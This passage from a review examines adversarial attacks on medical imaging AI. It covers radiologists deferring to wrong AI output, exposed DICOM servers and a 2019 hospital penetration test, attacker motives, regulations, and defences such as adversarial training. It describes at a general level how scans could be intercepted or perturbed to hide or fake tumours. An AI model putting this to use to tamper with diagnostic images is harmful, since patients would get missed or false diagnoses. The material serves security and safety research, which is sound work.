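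The unaided session always came first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of seeing the images again. But practice or memory should have reduced missed cancers, and boredom should have made the radiologists worse on all the images. They improved on the 78 images where the AI was right and got worse only where it was wrong, which is good evidence that the advice caused these changes.

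The setting was artificial in other ways. A person read each result aloud and waited for the radiologist's answer, so any radiologist who disagreed with the AI had to do so in front of a colleague. All six radiologists worked with the researchers and co-authored the paper. On the other hand, nobody's health was at stake, and the radiologists were probably less tired than on a normal shift.

### Records, boxes and other display choices

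Bernstein and colleagues conclude that a hospital can reduce the harm from wrong advice by deleting the AI's result after use or by marking the suspicious area. Their evidence for deletion is weak. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed that the company would delete the result (80.5% against 86.0%), but that is a difference of about two false alarms across 40 readings. The difference in missed cancers could easily be due to chance (P = 0.13).

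The proposed explanation is that a doctor who wrongly overrules a recorded AI result leaves evidence for a lawsuit. This is plausible, and the pressure to agree with the AI would be stronger in a real hospital than in an experiment without legal consequences. However, deleting the result would make it harder to find out later that someone had attacked the model.

The AI drew no box on the four cancers it called normal, yet radiologists missed fewer of them in the session with boxes (20.7% against 33.0%). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort and left them more attention for the images without one. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity could explain the difference just as well. The paper's abstract also describes every increase in errors as statistically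 significant, but the increase in false alarms with the box narrowly missed the usual threshold (P = 0.052).

The way software displays its output seems to matter in general. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, found that it changed how well radiologists detected nodules and masses on chest X-rays. The radiologists performed best with a different display from the one they preferred, so a hospital can't choose a display simply by asking its staff.

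### Radiologists follow a more accurate model more often

The sham AI in Bernstein's study had the same accuracy throughout. *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared two real models at Seoul National University Hospital. The team trained one on a full collection of images and the other on only 10% of it. Twenty chest radiologists and ten trainees first read 120 X-rays without AI. Half came from patients with lung cancer and contained 63 cancerous nodules in total. The team then split the readers into two groups with equal scores and had each group read the images again with one of the models, without telling them that there were two.

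*High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (RSNA, 2023) reports that the share of nodules readers found rose from 53% to 63% with the more accurate of two AI models, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Neither figure improved with the less accurate model. Readers also changed their answers more often when the advice came from the more accurate model, and *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* (Morton, 2023) reports that this held regardless of the readers' characteristics.

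Chang Min Park, who led the study, concludes that AI helps only when it performs at least as well as the reader. The published detection rates suggest that it may have to perform better than the reader. They are consistent with a split of 25 easy, 14 intermediate and 24 difficult nodules, of which the better model found 49 (78%) and the weaker one 36 (57%). The weaker model therefore found about as many nodules as the readers did on their own, but it still didn't help them. Readers with the better model found 63% of the nodules, although the model had marked 78%, so they must have rejected quite a few correct suggestions.

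One radiologist in the study, who had 16 years of experience, called an X-ray normal, then changed the answer to cancer after seeing that the better model had marked something in it. The patient had a 6.8 cm tumour. Another, with 17 years of experience, correctly marked a 3 cm cancer without AI, but changed the answer to normal in the later session after the weaker model reported the image as normal.

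More frequent changes aren't necessarily a sign of automation bias, since most of the better model's advice was right and following it was sensible. But the readers had no way of knowing which suggestions were wrong. If readers are more influenced by a model because it performs well, they are also more influenced by its occasional errors, including any that an attacker causes. One of the study's authors worked for Lunit, which sells AI for chest X-rays.

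### False all-clears and false alarms

Breast screening provides the clearest comparison between the two kinds of wrong advice. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years of experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial Lunit product. The team had chosen the images so that the product missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 normal breasts.

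Median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the product missed fell from 71% to 39%, which means the typical reader went from finding ten of them to finding five or six. The errors came from a real product, and the team selected images by those errors rather than by how well people had read them, so the baseline isn't inflated as Bernstein's probably was.

Readers improved on the 14 normal images with false marks, where their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The team takes this to mean that readers can dismiss false marks fairly well. The display may also have helped them. The product marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many marks indicated only slight suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in this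 image without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have correctly reassured them about doubtful spots.

Readers also looked at the missed cancers a little less actively, fixing their gaze 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the team's explanation that readers searched less when the software had marked nothing in the right area. Less searching may be part of the reason, but a 6% drop in the rate seems too small to explain a loss of nearly half the detected cancers. Some readers probably saw the spot and judged it harmless because the software hadn't marked it.

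A false all-clear could be more dangerous than a false mark because it is harder to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot in a second or two, but to reject a false all-clear, she has to search the whole image as she would without the software.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In it, 51 people judged medical images with AI advice. Measured against the original labels, they wrongly followed the AI in 15.6% of trials, accepting both false alarms and misses. The researchers then used an independent standard set by radiologists and kept only the 27 images that weren't ambiguous. The rate fell to 7.8%, and all the remaining errors were accepted AI misses. Incorrect labels had partly caused the apparent misplaced trust in false alarms.

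False alarms can still mislead readers, as Bernstein's results show, and inexperienced readers may be most at risk. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 after seeing the marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

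Experience was less protective in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated images on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The "AI" was again a sham, which suggested the correct category for the first ten images, so that readers would trust it, and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The gap overstates the harm compared with unaided reading, because correct suggestions also help. Neighbouring categories can also be hard to tell apart, so accepting a wrong suggestion doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

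Some of the harm from wrong AI advice may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, though some was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers significantly less accurate whatever its label. A careless colleague might therefore do as much damage per case as a faulty model, but the model could affect more cases.

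### One reader who copied the software

Averages hide large differences between individual readers. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, 120 of them with a single nodule or mass. The team drew boxes on the images to give the "AI" a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and told the radiologists these figures. The radiologists read with the boxes first and unaided second, the reverse of Bernstein's order. The table shows how each radiologist's results changed from unaided reading to reading with boxes.

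| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on nodules without a box (12 images) | 58% → 67% | 67% → 17% | 42% → 58% |
| Correct on normal images with a false box (12 images) | 100% → 92% | 58% → 17% | 100% → 83% |
| Sensitivity, all images | 68% → 81% | 79% → 81% | 60% → 79% |
| Specificity, all images | 95% → 77% | 63% → 82% | 97% → 87% |

With the boxes, the second radiologist had almost exactly the same sensitivity and specificity as the software and agreed with it on 94.6% of the images. On the 96 nodules the software marked correctly, this radiologist typically spent about 5 seconds on each image, while the other two spent 13 to 15.

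Copying the software mostly helped the second radiologist, who kept about the same sensitivity and raised far fewer false alarms. But of the 12 nodules the software missed, this radiologist found eight when reading alone and only two when using the software. A reader like this would offer almost no protection against an attack on the model, and a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

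### What is known about lung CT

The experiments above used X-rays, mammograms and brain scans. The closest equivalent for lung CT is a simulation with 20 Dutch radiologists, reported in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, 2024). Each radiologist assessed seven scans of patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with the output of a real AI model. In four of the scans, the model had marked at least one spot that wasn't a nodule.

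After seeing the model's output, the radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, the estimated probability of cancer in 32, and their advice on follow-up in only 12. Most of these changes were towards more nodules, a higher probability or an earlier scan. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed more often, in 82 assessments, and usually increased.

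That could mean that recording an opinion first gives radiologists some protection against wrong advice, or that follow-up rules make them harder to persuade on CT. But the study doesn't show how many of the changes were mistakes. It also couldn't test the most dangerous error, missing every nodule in a scan, because the model found at least one real nodule in each. The radiologists had also just completed a tutorial on the model's typical mistakes, and few hospitals would repeat that training before each shift.

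AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment that led to a similar recommendation. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category, so that the errors looked plausible, and tested six radiologists with and without heatmaps showing what had influenced the AI. They advise radiologists to read each image and write down their impression before they see the AI's result. The radiologist in Seoul who gave up a correct diagnosis of a 3 cm cancer had also read the image without AI first, but in a separate session, and might not have remembered it.

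### What AI assistance adds when nobody interferes

AI does help readers, though the benefit varies with the reader and the product. In *AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues used 519 X-rays from the NLST, the American screening trial. Five radiologists and three trainees read them without AI, and again at least four weeks later with Lunit's software. With AI, the trainees recommended a CT scan for 70.2% of patients with visible lung cancer, up from 54.7%. The radiologists' sensitivity did not fall, and they recommended unnecessary scans for 11.7% of patients without cancer, down from 16.4%. In this study the AI compensated for the trainees' tendency to miss cancers and the radiologists' tendency to be too cautious.

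A trial in a health screening centre randomly assigned 10,476 people to have their chest X-rays read with or without AI, according to RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023). Radiologists found nodules large enough to need action in 31 people with AI and 13 without it, out of 5,238 in each group. They detected malignant nodules in eight people in the AI group and none in the other group, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting*.

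A comparable CT trial at Seoul National University Hospital included 911 adults without symptoms. Yee reports in *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* that radiologists using AI found Lung-RADS-positive nodules in 16.9% of people, compared with 10.3% without it, and recommended follow-up scans about twice as often (15.3% compared with 7.4%). No one in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer in the following seven months or so. The trial was too small and its follow-up too short to show whether the extra nodules were early cancers or only led to unnecessary follow-up. Reading a scan took about three minutes in both groups.

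In 2026, a team at the Technical University of Munich tested four commercial AI tools with five radiologists who had 1 to 6 years of experience. Each radiologist read X-rays from 1,200 patients five times, once alone and once with each tool. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that none of the tools consistently improved accuracy, though three of the five radiologists read 6 to 17 seconds faster per case with AI and four felt more confident. For lung nodules and fluid around the lung, several pairings of radiologist and tool did worse because of extra false positives.

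The Munich team judged the answers against the original clinical reports and any available CT findings. If the first doctor had overlooked a small nodule and the patient never had a CT scan, a radiologist who found it with AI would count as wrong. Some of the false positives may have been real findings. But the radiologists became more confident without becoming more accurate, as one would expect if they were relying on the software for some of their checking.

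### From ordinary mistakes to attacks

These experiments tested radiologists with invented AI results or the natural errors of real products, not with perturbed images. The computer experiments did perturb images, but they didn't show the model's changed output to a radiologist who had to make a decision. It is therefore an assumption that radiologists would respond to errors caused by perturbations as they did to the errors in these experiments, though a reasonable one in many cases. A radiologist who sees the word "normal" next to an X-ray can't tell whether it comes from a weakness in the model, a researcher's script or an attack. If the image looks the same to her and the output is the same, her response should be the same too.

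The assumption is strongest for an attack on a single doubtful case, such as a small nodule partly hidden by a rib. The four cancers in Bernstein's study were small or subtle, and radiologists often accepted the AI's wrong advice. An attacker who chose a similar case would have much the same conditions, with the added advantage that the AI might have been reliable for months beforehand. In these experiments, the AI was wrong fairly often, for 12 of 90 images in Bernstein's study and 28 of 60 in the mammography study. If radiologists follow accurate models more readily, as the Seoul study suggests, the experiments may underestimate how often a rare, targeted attack would succeed.

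The assumption is weaker when the cancer is obvious. Models tend to miss the same nodules that people find difficult. The better model in Seoul found all of the easy nodules and fewer than half of the difficult ones. But a perturbation can make a model miss a large, bright tumour that no radiologist would normally overlook. A radiologist who saw such a tumour might well trust her eyes over the software. On CT, the rules on nodule size would also support her.

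Two findings count against relying on this. The 3 cm cancer in Seoul was large, and the radiologist had already found it before deferring to the software. A contradiction also helps only if the radiologist notices the tumour. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% of them missed a picture of a gorilla in the last scan that was 48 times the size of an average nodule. The result shows that radiologists can miss something large and in plain view, especially in a stack of hundreds of slices where the software has marked other places, although they weren't looking for gorillas and do look for large tumours.

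An attack on many scans at once would also be easier to notice than one on a single patient. Users would soon lose trust in a product that suddenly missed obvious tumours every day. They might still not suspect an attack, because ordinary products differ so much in sensitivity. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a comparison of seven commercial tools for finding lung cancer on X-rays, in which sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. A radiologist who overrules a wrong result protects that patient, but she will probably attribute the error to the software's usual limits.

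How radiologists respond to altered images shown with a model's output hasn't been tested, but researchers could do this without entering a hospital system. They would perturb a set of public images, record the model's output for each, and show radiologists the altered images with that output. The set would need both subtle and obvious cancers, and radiologists would also have to read the same images unaided for comparison. Some radiologists would have to give their own opinion before seeing the model's and others afterwards, because the experiments so far don't show how much giving an opinion first protects radiologists from wrong advice.

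## Evidence from hospitals: access, incidents and rules

In the experiments, the researchers already had the image files on their own computers. A real attacker would have to reach a patient's scan inside a hospital's systems and change it before anyone read it. Evidence on whether this could happen comes from one authorised break-in, decoy servers, reports of real incidents and counts of imaging servers that anyone can reach over the internet.

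### From the scanner to the reader

A technician runs the CT scanner from a workstation, which sends the scan to the hospital's image archive, the PACS. The radiologist opens the archived scan on her own workstation, and her report goes into a separate system that tracks orders and results. AI software usually receives its own copy of the scan and sends back marks or a score.

Nearly all of this equipment uses DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), a standard for image files and how machines exchange them. A DICOM file holds the pixel values and details such as the patient's name and the date of the scan. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, explain that engineers designed the standard when hospital networks had no connection to the internet, so they assumed that other machines on the network could be trusted. DICOM offers encryption and login checks,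 but makers and hospitals can leave them off.

If someone alters a scan before it reaches the archive, both the radiologist and the AI software read the altered version. If someone alters only the copy sent to the AI software, the radiologist still has the genuine scan but may receive wrong advice about it.

### What the 2019 penetration test established

Mirsky and colleagues, whose forged scans misled radiologists in nearly every blind reading, also tested whether they could access scans in a working hospital. The hospital gave permission but didn't tell its staff when or where the test would happen, according to AuntMinnie's *AI malware deceives radiologists with fake tumors on CT* (2019).

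The team entered the radiology department and intercepted a CT scan of a medical dummy as it crossed the hospital's internal network. The hospital's system sent the scan twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have been encrypted, and the team could read it both times. Within ten minutes, they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

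In their abstract, Mirsky and colleagues state that they "intercepted and manipulated CT scans in an active hospital network", but in their account of the test they describe only intercepting scans. Someone who controls the connection between two machines can often change the data passing through it, so altering the scans may have taken little extra work. But no radiologist at the hospital received an altered scan, so the test doesn't show whether anyone there would have noticed one.

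The test also covered only one hospital, and the researchers had to enter the building. They asked about practice elsewhere and learned that hospitals don't commonly encrypt internal image traffic. Some have old scanners and databases that can't handle encryption. Others assume that a network without a direct internet connection doesn't need it, which is wrong if an intruder can walk in. The US health department (HHS) briefed the health sector on the attack that same year in *Medical Device Image* (2019).

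### Imaging servers open to the internet

Some imaging servers can be reached over the internet. In 2018, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 of them using a search engine for internet-connected devices. Three teams have published newer counts.

| Count | Date of scan | DICOM servers or services |
|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues | 2018 | 1,849 |
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,780 with authentication flaws |
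| Huq and Alves | November–December 2025 | 3,627 |
| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | 3,979 |

The teams searched in different ways, so the table doesn't show that exposure has doubled since 2018. An earlier worldwide scan by Stites and Pianykh found 2,774 servers, more than the 2018 count.

*Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful of the new counts. The researchers contacted every ordinary internet address on the usual DICOM ports, and 6,646 machines answered like imaging services. They removed 2,625 (39%) that looked like decoys or faulty responders. Of the remaining 4,021, 3,979 accepted the connection without a password or encryption, and 42 refused it.

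The filtering is open to question. The team discarded 1,194 machines partly because they didn't identify their software, which the standard requires them to do. Huq and Alves, who work for a security company, counted about 1,175 servers as genuine despite the same omission. Without those servers, their total would drop to around 2,450.

The much lower figure in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) came from a single scan, whereas Yaben's team scanned the internet three times. That could explain part of the gap, since many of these machines don't stay reachable. About half of the services that Yaben's team reached in January were unreachable by April. Brüggemann and colleagues also looked at two other healthcare protocols, and 94.4% of all the exposed systems they found offered no encryption.

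Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses of exposed machines to hospitals, plus several to clinics, although many owners can't be identified from an internet address. In the UK, Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 reachable imaging systems. Many exposed servers hold real patient data. In 2023, Yazdanmehr found 3,806 servers that together gave access to more than 16 million personal records.

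None of these counts measures how many patients' scans an outsider could change. Yaben's team sent each server only a harmless test message, to avoid touching medical data. They infer that a server that answers a stranger's test message would probably accept other commands too. They found some support for this in their laboratory, where they installed six imaging products with the standard settings. Each let any machine that connected use all its functions, including storing files. However, an exposed server might be a backup, a research machine or a veterinary archive that no radiologist uses for diagnosis.

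The counts also leave out most of the risk inside hospitals. An archive unreachable from the internet may still share a network with office computers that have internet access, and a staff member may already have access to the archive.

Warnings have had little effect so far. Yaben's team reported its findings to software makers and emergency response teams, then scanned again. Fewer than 5% of the changes between the two scans were real improvements in security, and the team couldn't tell whether the warnings had caused them.

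### What visitors do with a decoy archive

Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026), in *DICOMHawk*, ran up to three honeypots between June 2025 and August 2026. These were decoy imaging archives that held public scans under invented names and recorded what visitors did. They recorded 9,889 connections but only 93 commands. Visitors used 66 of these to check that the server was working, 26 to search for records and one to retrieve a study. Nobody tried to store a file, which an attacker would have to do to plant an altered scan there.

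The team adds 40 login attempts with medical-sounding usernames or passwords, bringing the total to 67 "medical-related attacks" from 15 addresses. Even this small number probably overstates the threat. Of the 26 searches, 17 came from addresses at two universities, and the team thinks the busier one was running a research survey. Some of the login attempts came from home internet connections in India, with usernames such as "nurse" and "ortho". These may have come from an intruder guessing usernames or from hospital staff on the wrong login page.

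The decoys were in a university network and commercial data centres, so they could attract only people looking for any imaging server. Someone who wanted to alter a particular patient's scan would target the hospital that held it.

### Real incidents

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone altering a patient's scan to change a diagnosis. The confirmed attacks on hospitals have involved stolen data or disrupted services.

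In November and December 2025, an outsider connected to the image archive of six South Korean military hospitals, which held images of about 1.15 million people, according to Asia Today's *군, 115만명 의료정보 담긴 시스템 뚫렸다…국방부 “재발방지 대책마련”* (2026). Auditors discovered the access only in April 2026. Officials estimated from the network traffic that the intruder might have taken the equivalent of about 1,000 X-rays, but they haven't confirmed a leak. Asia Today reports no changes to any image, but the case shows that outsiders can reach a working archive and go undetected for months.

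Attacks that disrupt hospitals are common. *Cybersecurity in the Healthcare Sector* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, cites 351 significant attacks on healthcare facilities between 2022 and 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* (2026) describes a survey of 551 healthcare professionals, 24% of whom said that attacks had affected their organisation's medical devices in the past year. RunSafe Security, the company behind the survey, claims that the effects could range from late scans and postponed procedures to interruptions in critical care. The company sells security software, so it has an interest in a high figure.

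*FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a security flaw in IntelePACS, a widely used image archive, led to a recall in November 2026. Such a recall shows that an attack was possible, but not that one took place.

One article, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), claims a confirmed attack on an NHS trust in the East of England. According to the article, someone added the same imperceptible perturbation to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks, supposedly to make an AI screening system miss abnormal findings. But the article names no author, hospital or software maker, so readers can't check the story.

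The story's details also conflict. The attacker supposedly pushed the model towards confident "normal" results, but the software maker supposedly noticed because the scores had drifted towards the middle of the range. Even if the story is true, radiologists also reviewed the cases, and the article includes no example of a changed diagnosis.

### Why a lack of cases is weak evidence

A tumour successfully removed from a scan would look like an ordinary missed cancer. Low-dose CT missed about six in every hundred cancers in the first round of the NLST, so one more would not stand out. If the patient's doctors later went back to the scan, they would open the same altered file and find no tumour in it. They might conclude that the cancer had grown unusually fast.

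Even if further tests did not find the fabricated nodule, doctors would probably assume it had been an infection that cleared up. Investigators might have nothing to compare the scan with unless the hospital keeps a protected copy of the original or a record of every change to the file.

This explains how tampering could stay hidden, but it isn't evidence that tampering happens, because there would also be no confirmed cases if nobody had ever altered a patient's scan.

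Some kinds of tampering would probably come to light. An extortionist has to tell the hospital about the tampering, and a terrorist wants the public to know. An attack on hundreds of scans would leave many patients with later tests that contradicted their first ones. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare or don't happen, but it is much weaker evidence about secret changes to individual scans.

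### Who would gain from altering a scan?

Mirsky and colleagues list motives that range from insurance fraud to murder, while Finlayson and colleagues focus on financial ones. An attacker can achieve most of these aims more easily by other means.

A dishonest doctor in the United States can overcharge an insurer by billing for a more serious condition, which is known as upcoding. Altering an image would help her only if the insurer wanted proof from the scan. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to start using algorithms to confirm some diagnoses before they pay. She could then submit another patient's scan, but medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect the swap by comparing the scan with earlier ones. A perturbed image would pass that check because it shows the right patient. She also wouldn't need to break into a computer system, since her own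 clinic produces the images. Billing fraud is therefore one of the more plausible uses of a perturbation, but only if payment comes to depend on a model's output.

Drug trials offer larger rewards for altering images. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval. Regulators increasingly accept medical images as evidence that a drug works, so someone running a trial could alter scans to make tumours look smaller. They would have to forge scans of many patients, though, and keep each patient's series consistent over time. Changing the recorded measurements would be easier, although independent readers with the original scans could catch it.

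Patients could also alter their own scans to support a false insurance claim. Mirsky and colleagues consider this easier at a small clinic than in a hospital. They give the example of a patient who stages an accident and then adds a small brain haemorrhage to the scan, which an insurer would find hard to disprove. Lung cancer is less suited to this fraud because an insurer can ask for the biopsy result.

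Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an extortionist could alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. Criminals can already extort hospitals without forging images, by using ransomware to lock files until the hospital pays. But a criminal who proved she had altered one scan could make a hospital doubt its whole archive, so she might not need to forge many.

Altering scans is an unreliable way to harm a particular person. An attacker can hide a tumour only if the victim already has one and is about to be scanned, and even then the delay in treatment might not change the outcome. Forging a medical letter would be a simpler way to frighten a political candidate into withdrawing than fabricating a tumour. Brüggemann and colleagues point out that attackers who can change medical records might also threaten patients by altering their medication doses.

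Altering a scan mainly helps an attacker by making the harm look like an illness or a doctor's mistake. Few criminals need to hide harm this way, but those who do would also try hardest to avoid leaving traces.

### What regulators require

Several rules already cover the security of medical software, but few mention altered images. The table separates duties now in force from duties that take effect later, and from advice and drafts.

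| Rule or document | Status | What it asks of makers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding since March 2023 | Plan for security flaws, supply updates and list software components |
| FDA guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices (2025) | Advice | Build in controls, including checks that nobody has changed incoming data |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Draft | Address threats specific to AI, including inputs altered to deceive a model |
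| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Follow the state of the art in information security |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law, but for most AI medical devices the duty starts on 2 August 2028 | Make high-risk AI accurate, robust and secure against attack |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to clear a new connected device if its maker doesn't meet section 524B. Its guidance has less force, because a maker may satisfy the law another way. The FDA document that deals most directly with perturbations was published as a draft, so it wasn't the agency's settled advice at the time.

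Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Diagnostic software counts as high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most such software in Europe.

This duty was due to start in August 2027 for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for selecting job applicants. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from the direct application of these duties, but this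 would take effect only if the EU's lawmakers adopted it.

Article 15 clearly covers a perturbation that makes a model overlook a visible tumour, but it fits content tampering less well. A model that reports a fabricated nodule has read the image correctly, so its maker could argue that the model made no mistake. The hospital is largely responsible for protecting the scan before it reaches the model.

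Hospitals must protect patient data by law, mainly under HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the EU. Yaben and colleagues conclude that the exposed servers violate both laws because they lack encryption and access controls. This slightly overstates HIPAA's encryption requirement, since the current rule lets an organisation use an equivalent safeguard if it documents its reasons. But a server that holds patient records and accepts connections from anyone would be hard to defend under either law.

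Imaging departments can also follow new cybersecurity guidelines from two American professional societies, the ACR and SIIM (Healthcare in Europe, *Radiology vs. ransomware*, 2026). These guidelines are not legally binding.

The rules for new products also do little about the equipment that hospitals already own. Section 524B applies when a maker submits a device to the FDA, and the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to systems already on sale only if their makers change the design significantly. In response to the CT-GAN study, the FDA official Suzanne Schwartz said in 2019 that some hospitals still had 20-year-old infrastructure and that many couldn't afford more secure equipment. She said the solution would require changes "well beyond devices", including to hospital networks.

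## Tests of defences

Few hospitals can quickly replace old scanners and networks, but they have other defences against altered images. Developers can make a model harder to mislead, software can check each image for signs of alteration before anyone reads it, and a digital signature can reveal whether a file has changed since the scan. Most of the experiments test the first two defences.

### Training on the worst perturbation

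Ordinary training looks for the parameters, θ, that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done her worst to every image:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. The software approximates the maximum with a few steps of PGD, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Each adjustment gives the model new weak points, so the software has to keep computing new perturbations.

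In the linear example with 4,096 pixels, an ε of 0.01 could shift the score by 0.41, so the model withstands the attack only if its score is more than 0.41 on the correct side of zero. Shrinking all the weights equally wouldn't help, because the score would shrink too. A defence has to remove the weights that help the attacker more than they help the diagnosis.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) showed that this sacrifice means losing diagnostic information. They made small changes to training images until a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then used that class as the image's label. To a radiologist, these would look like ordinary images with random labels. Yet a second network trained only on them reached 81.6% accuracy on genuine chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The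 faint patterns that an attacker exploits are therefore also real clues to the diagnosis.

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on those clues. In five medical image datasets, including chest X-rays and CT slices, it lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Under AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, ordinary networks classified at most 0.04% of images correctly, while adversarially trained networks classified 57% to 74% correctly.

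The measured accuracy of a defended model depends a good deal on the attack used to test it. *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, a general machine learning paper, reports that one adversarially trained network was 80.2% accurate on clean images, 52.2% under FGSM, 49.1% under ten steps of PGD and 45.6% under AutoAttack. Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack, the strongest of these attacks, which makes their figures more convincing than most. However, their images measured only 32 × 32 pixels, and a larger image gives an attacker more pixels to change.

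### A nodule detector trained on hard cases

*No Surprises*, the 2020 study of a nodule detector for low-dose CT, also tested a defence. In the detector, one group of networks proposed possible nodules and a second network decided which were real. The team, from the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers, attacked the second network and added the results to its training data, including noise that hid real nodules and noise that the network mistook for a nodule.

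The team also added synthetic nodules that were hard for the network to recognise. They made each nodule with an image generator, which turns a list of numbers into an image, and used PGD to change those numbers until the network's confidence fell. The resulting nodules were often small and hazy, a type that is rare in training data.

The table shows the effect of each addition. Sensitivity was measured on 272 clean NLST scans with 131 nodules and averaged over seven settings that allow from 1/8 to 8 false alarms per scan. The other columns give the network's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that a small block of the scan contains a nodule.

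| Added to training | Sensitivity, clean scans | Real nodule, clean | Real nodule, attacked | No nodule, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.6% | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Hard synthetic nodules | 87.9% | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Attack noise | 85.6% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Both | 86.7% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary random noise | 86.3% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The synthetic nodules helped most on clean scans. At the strictest setting, one false alarm per eight scans, they raised sensitivity from 53.7% to 74.4%. The attack noise best protected real nodules under attack and didn't lower performance on clean scans, though with only 131 nodules a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

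The protection may be weaker than it looks, because the team computed the test attacks on the original network, not the hardened ones. Training on ordinary random noise, which isn't designed to counter any attack, raised confidence in attacked nodules from 0.25 to 0.78 (last row of the table). Part of the gain may therefore have come from changing the network after the team had computed the attacks.

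The team acknowledges that an attacker could use the same method against the hardened network, but found this hard to do without visible artefacts. That would be a gain, since a radiologist might notice the artefacts, but the paper gives no success rate for these attempts. The team also left the first stage undefended, and a nodule that this stage misses never reaches the second.

### Why the attack images have to be fresh

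*No Surprises* used attack images prepared before the final training began. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes a similar defence, which adds ready-made attack images to a classifier's training set. There is some evidence that this gives little protection against new attacks.

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, tested two defences on a model that looks for faint cylinders, 3 to 7 mm across, in CT images of a plastic block. The model rates how clearly each cylinder shows and marks its location, which helps hospitals choose a radiation dose. Retraining the model several times on ready-made attack images did not make it more robust, but computing new perturbations throughout training did.

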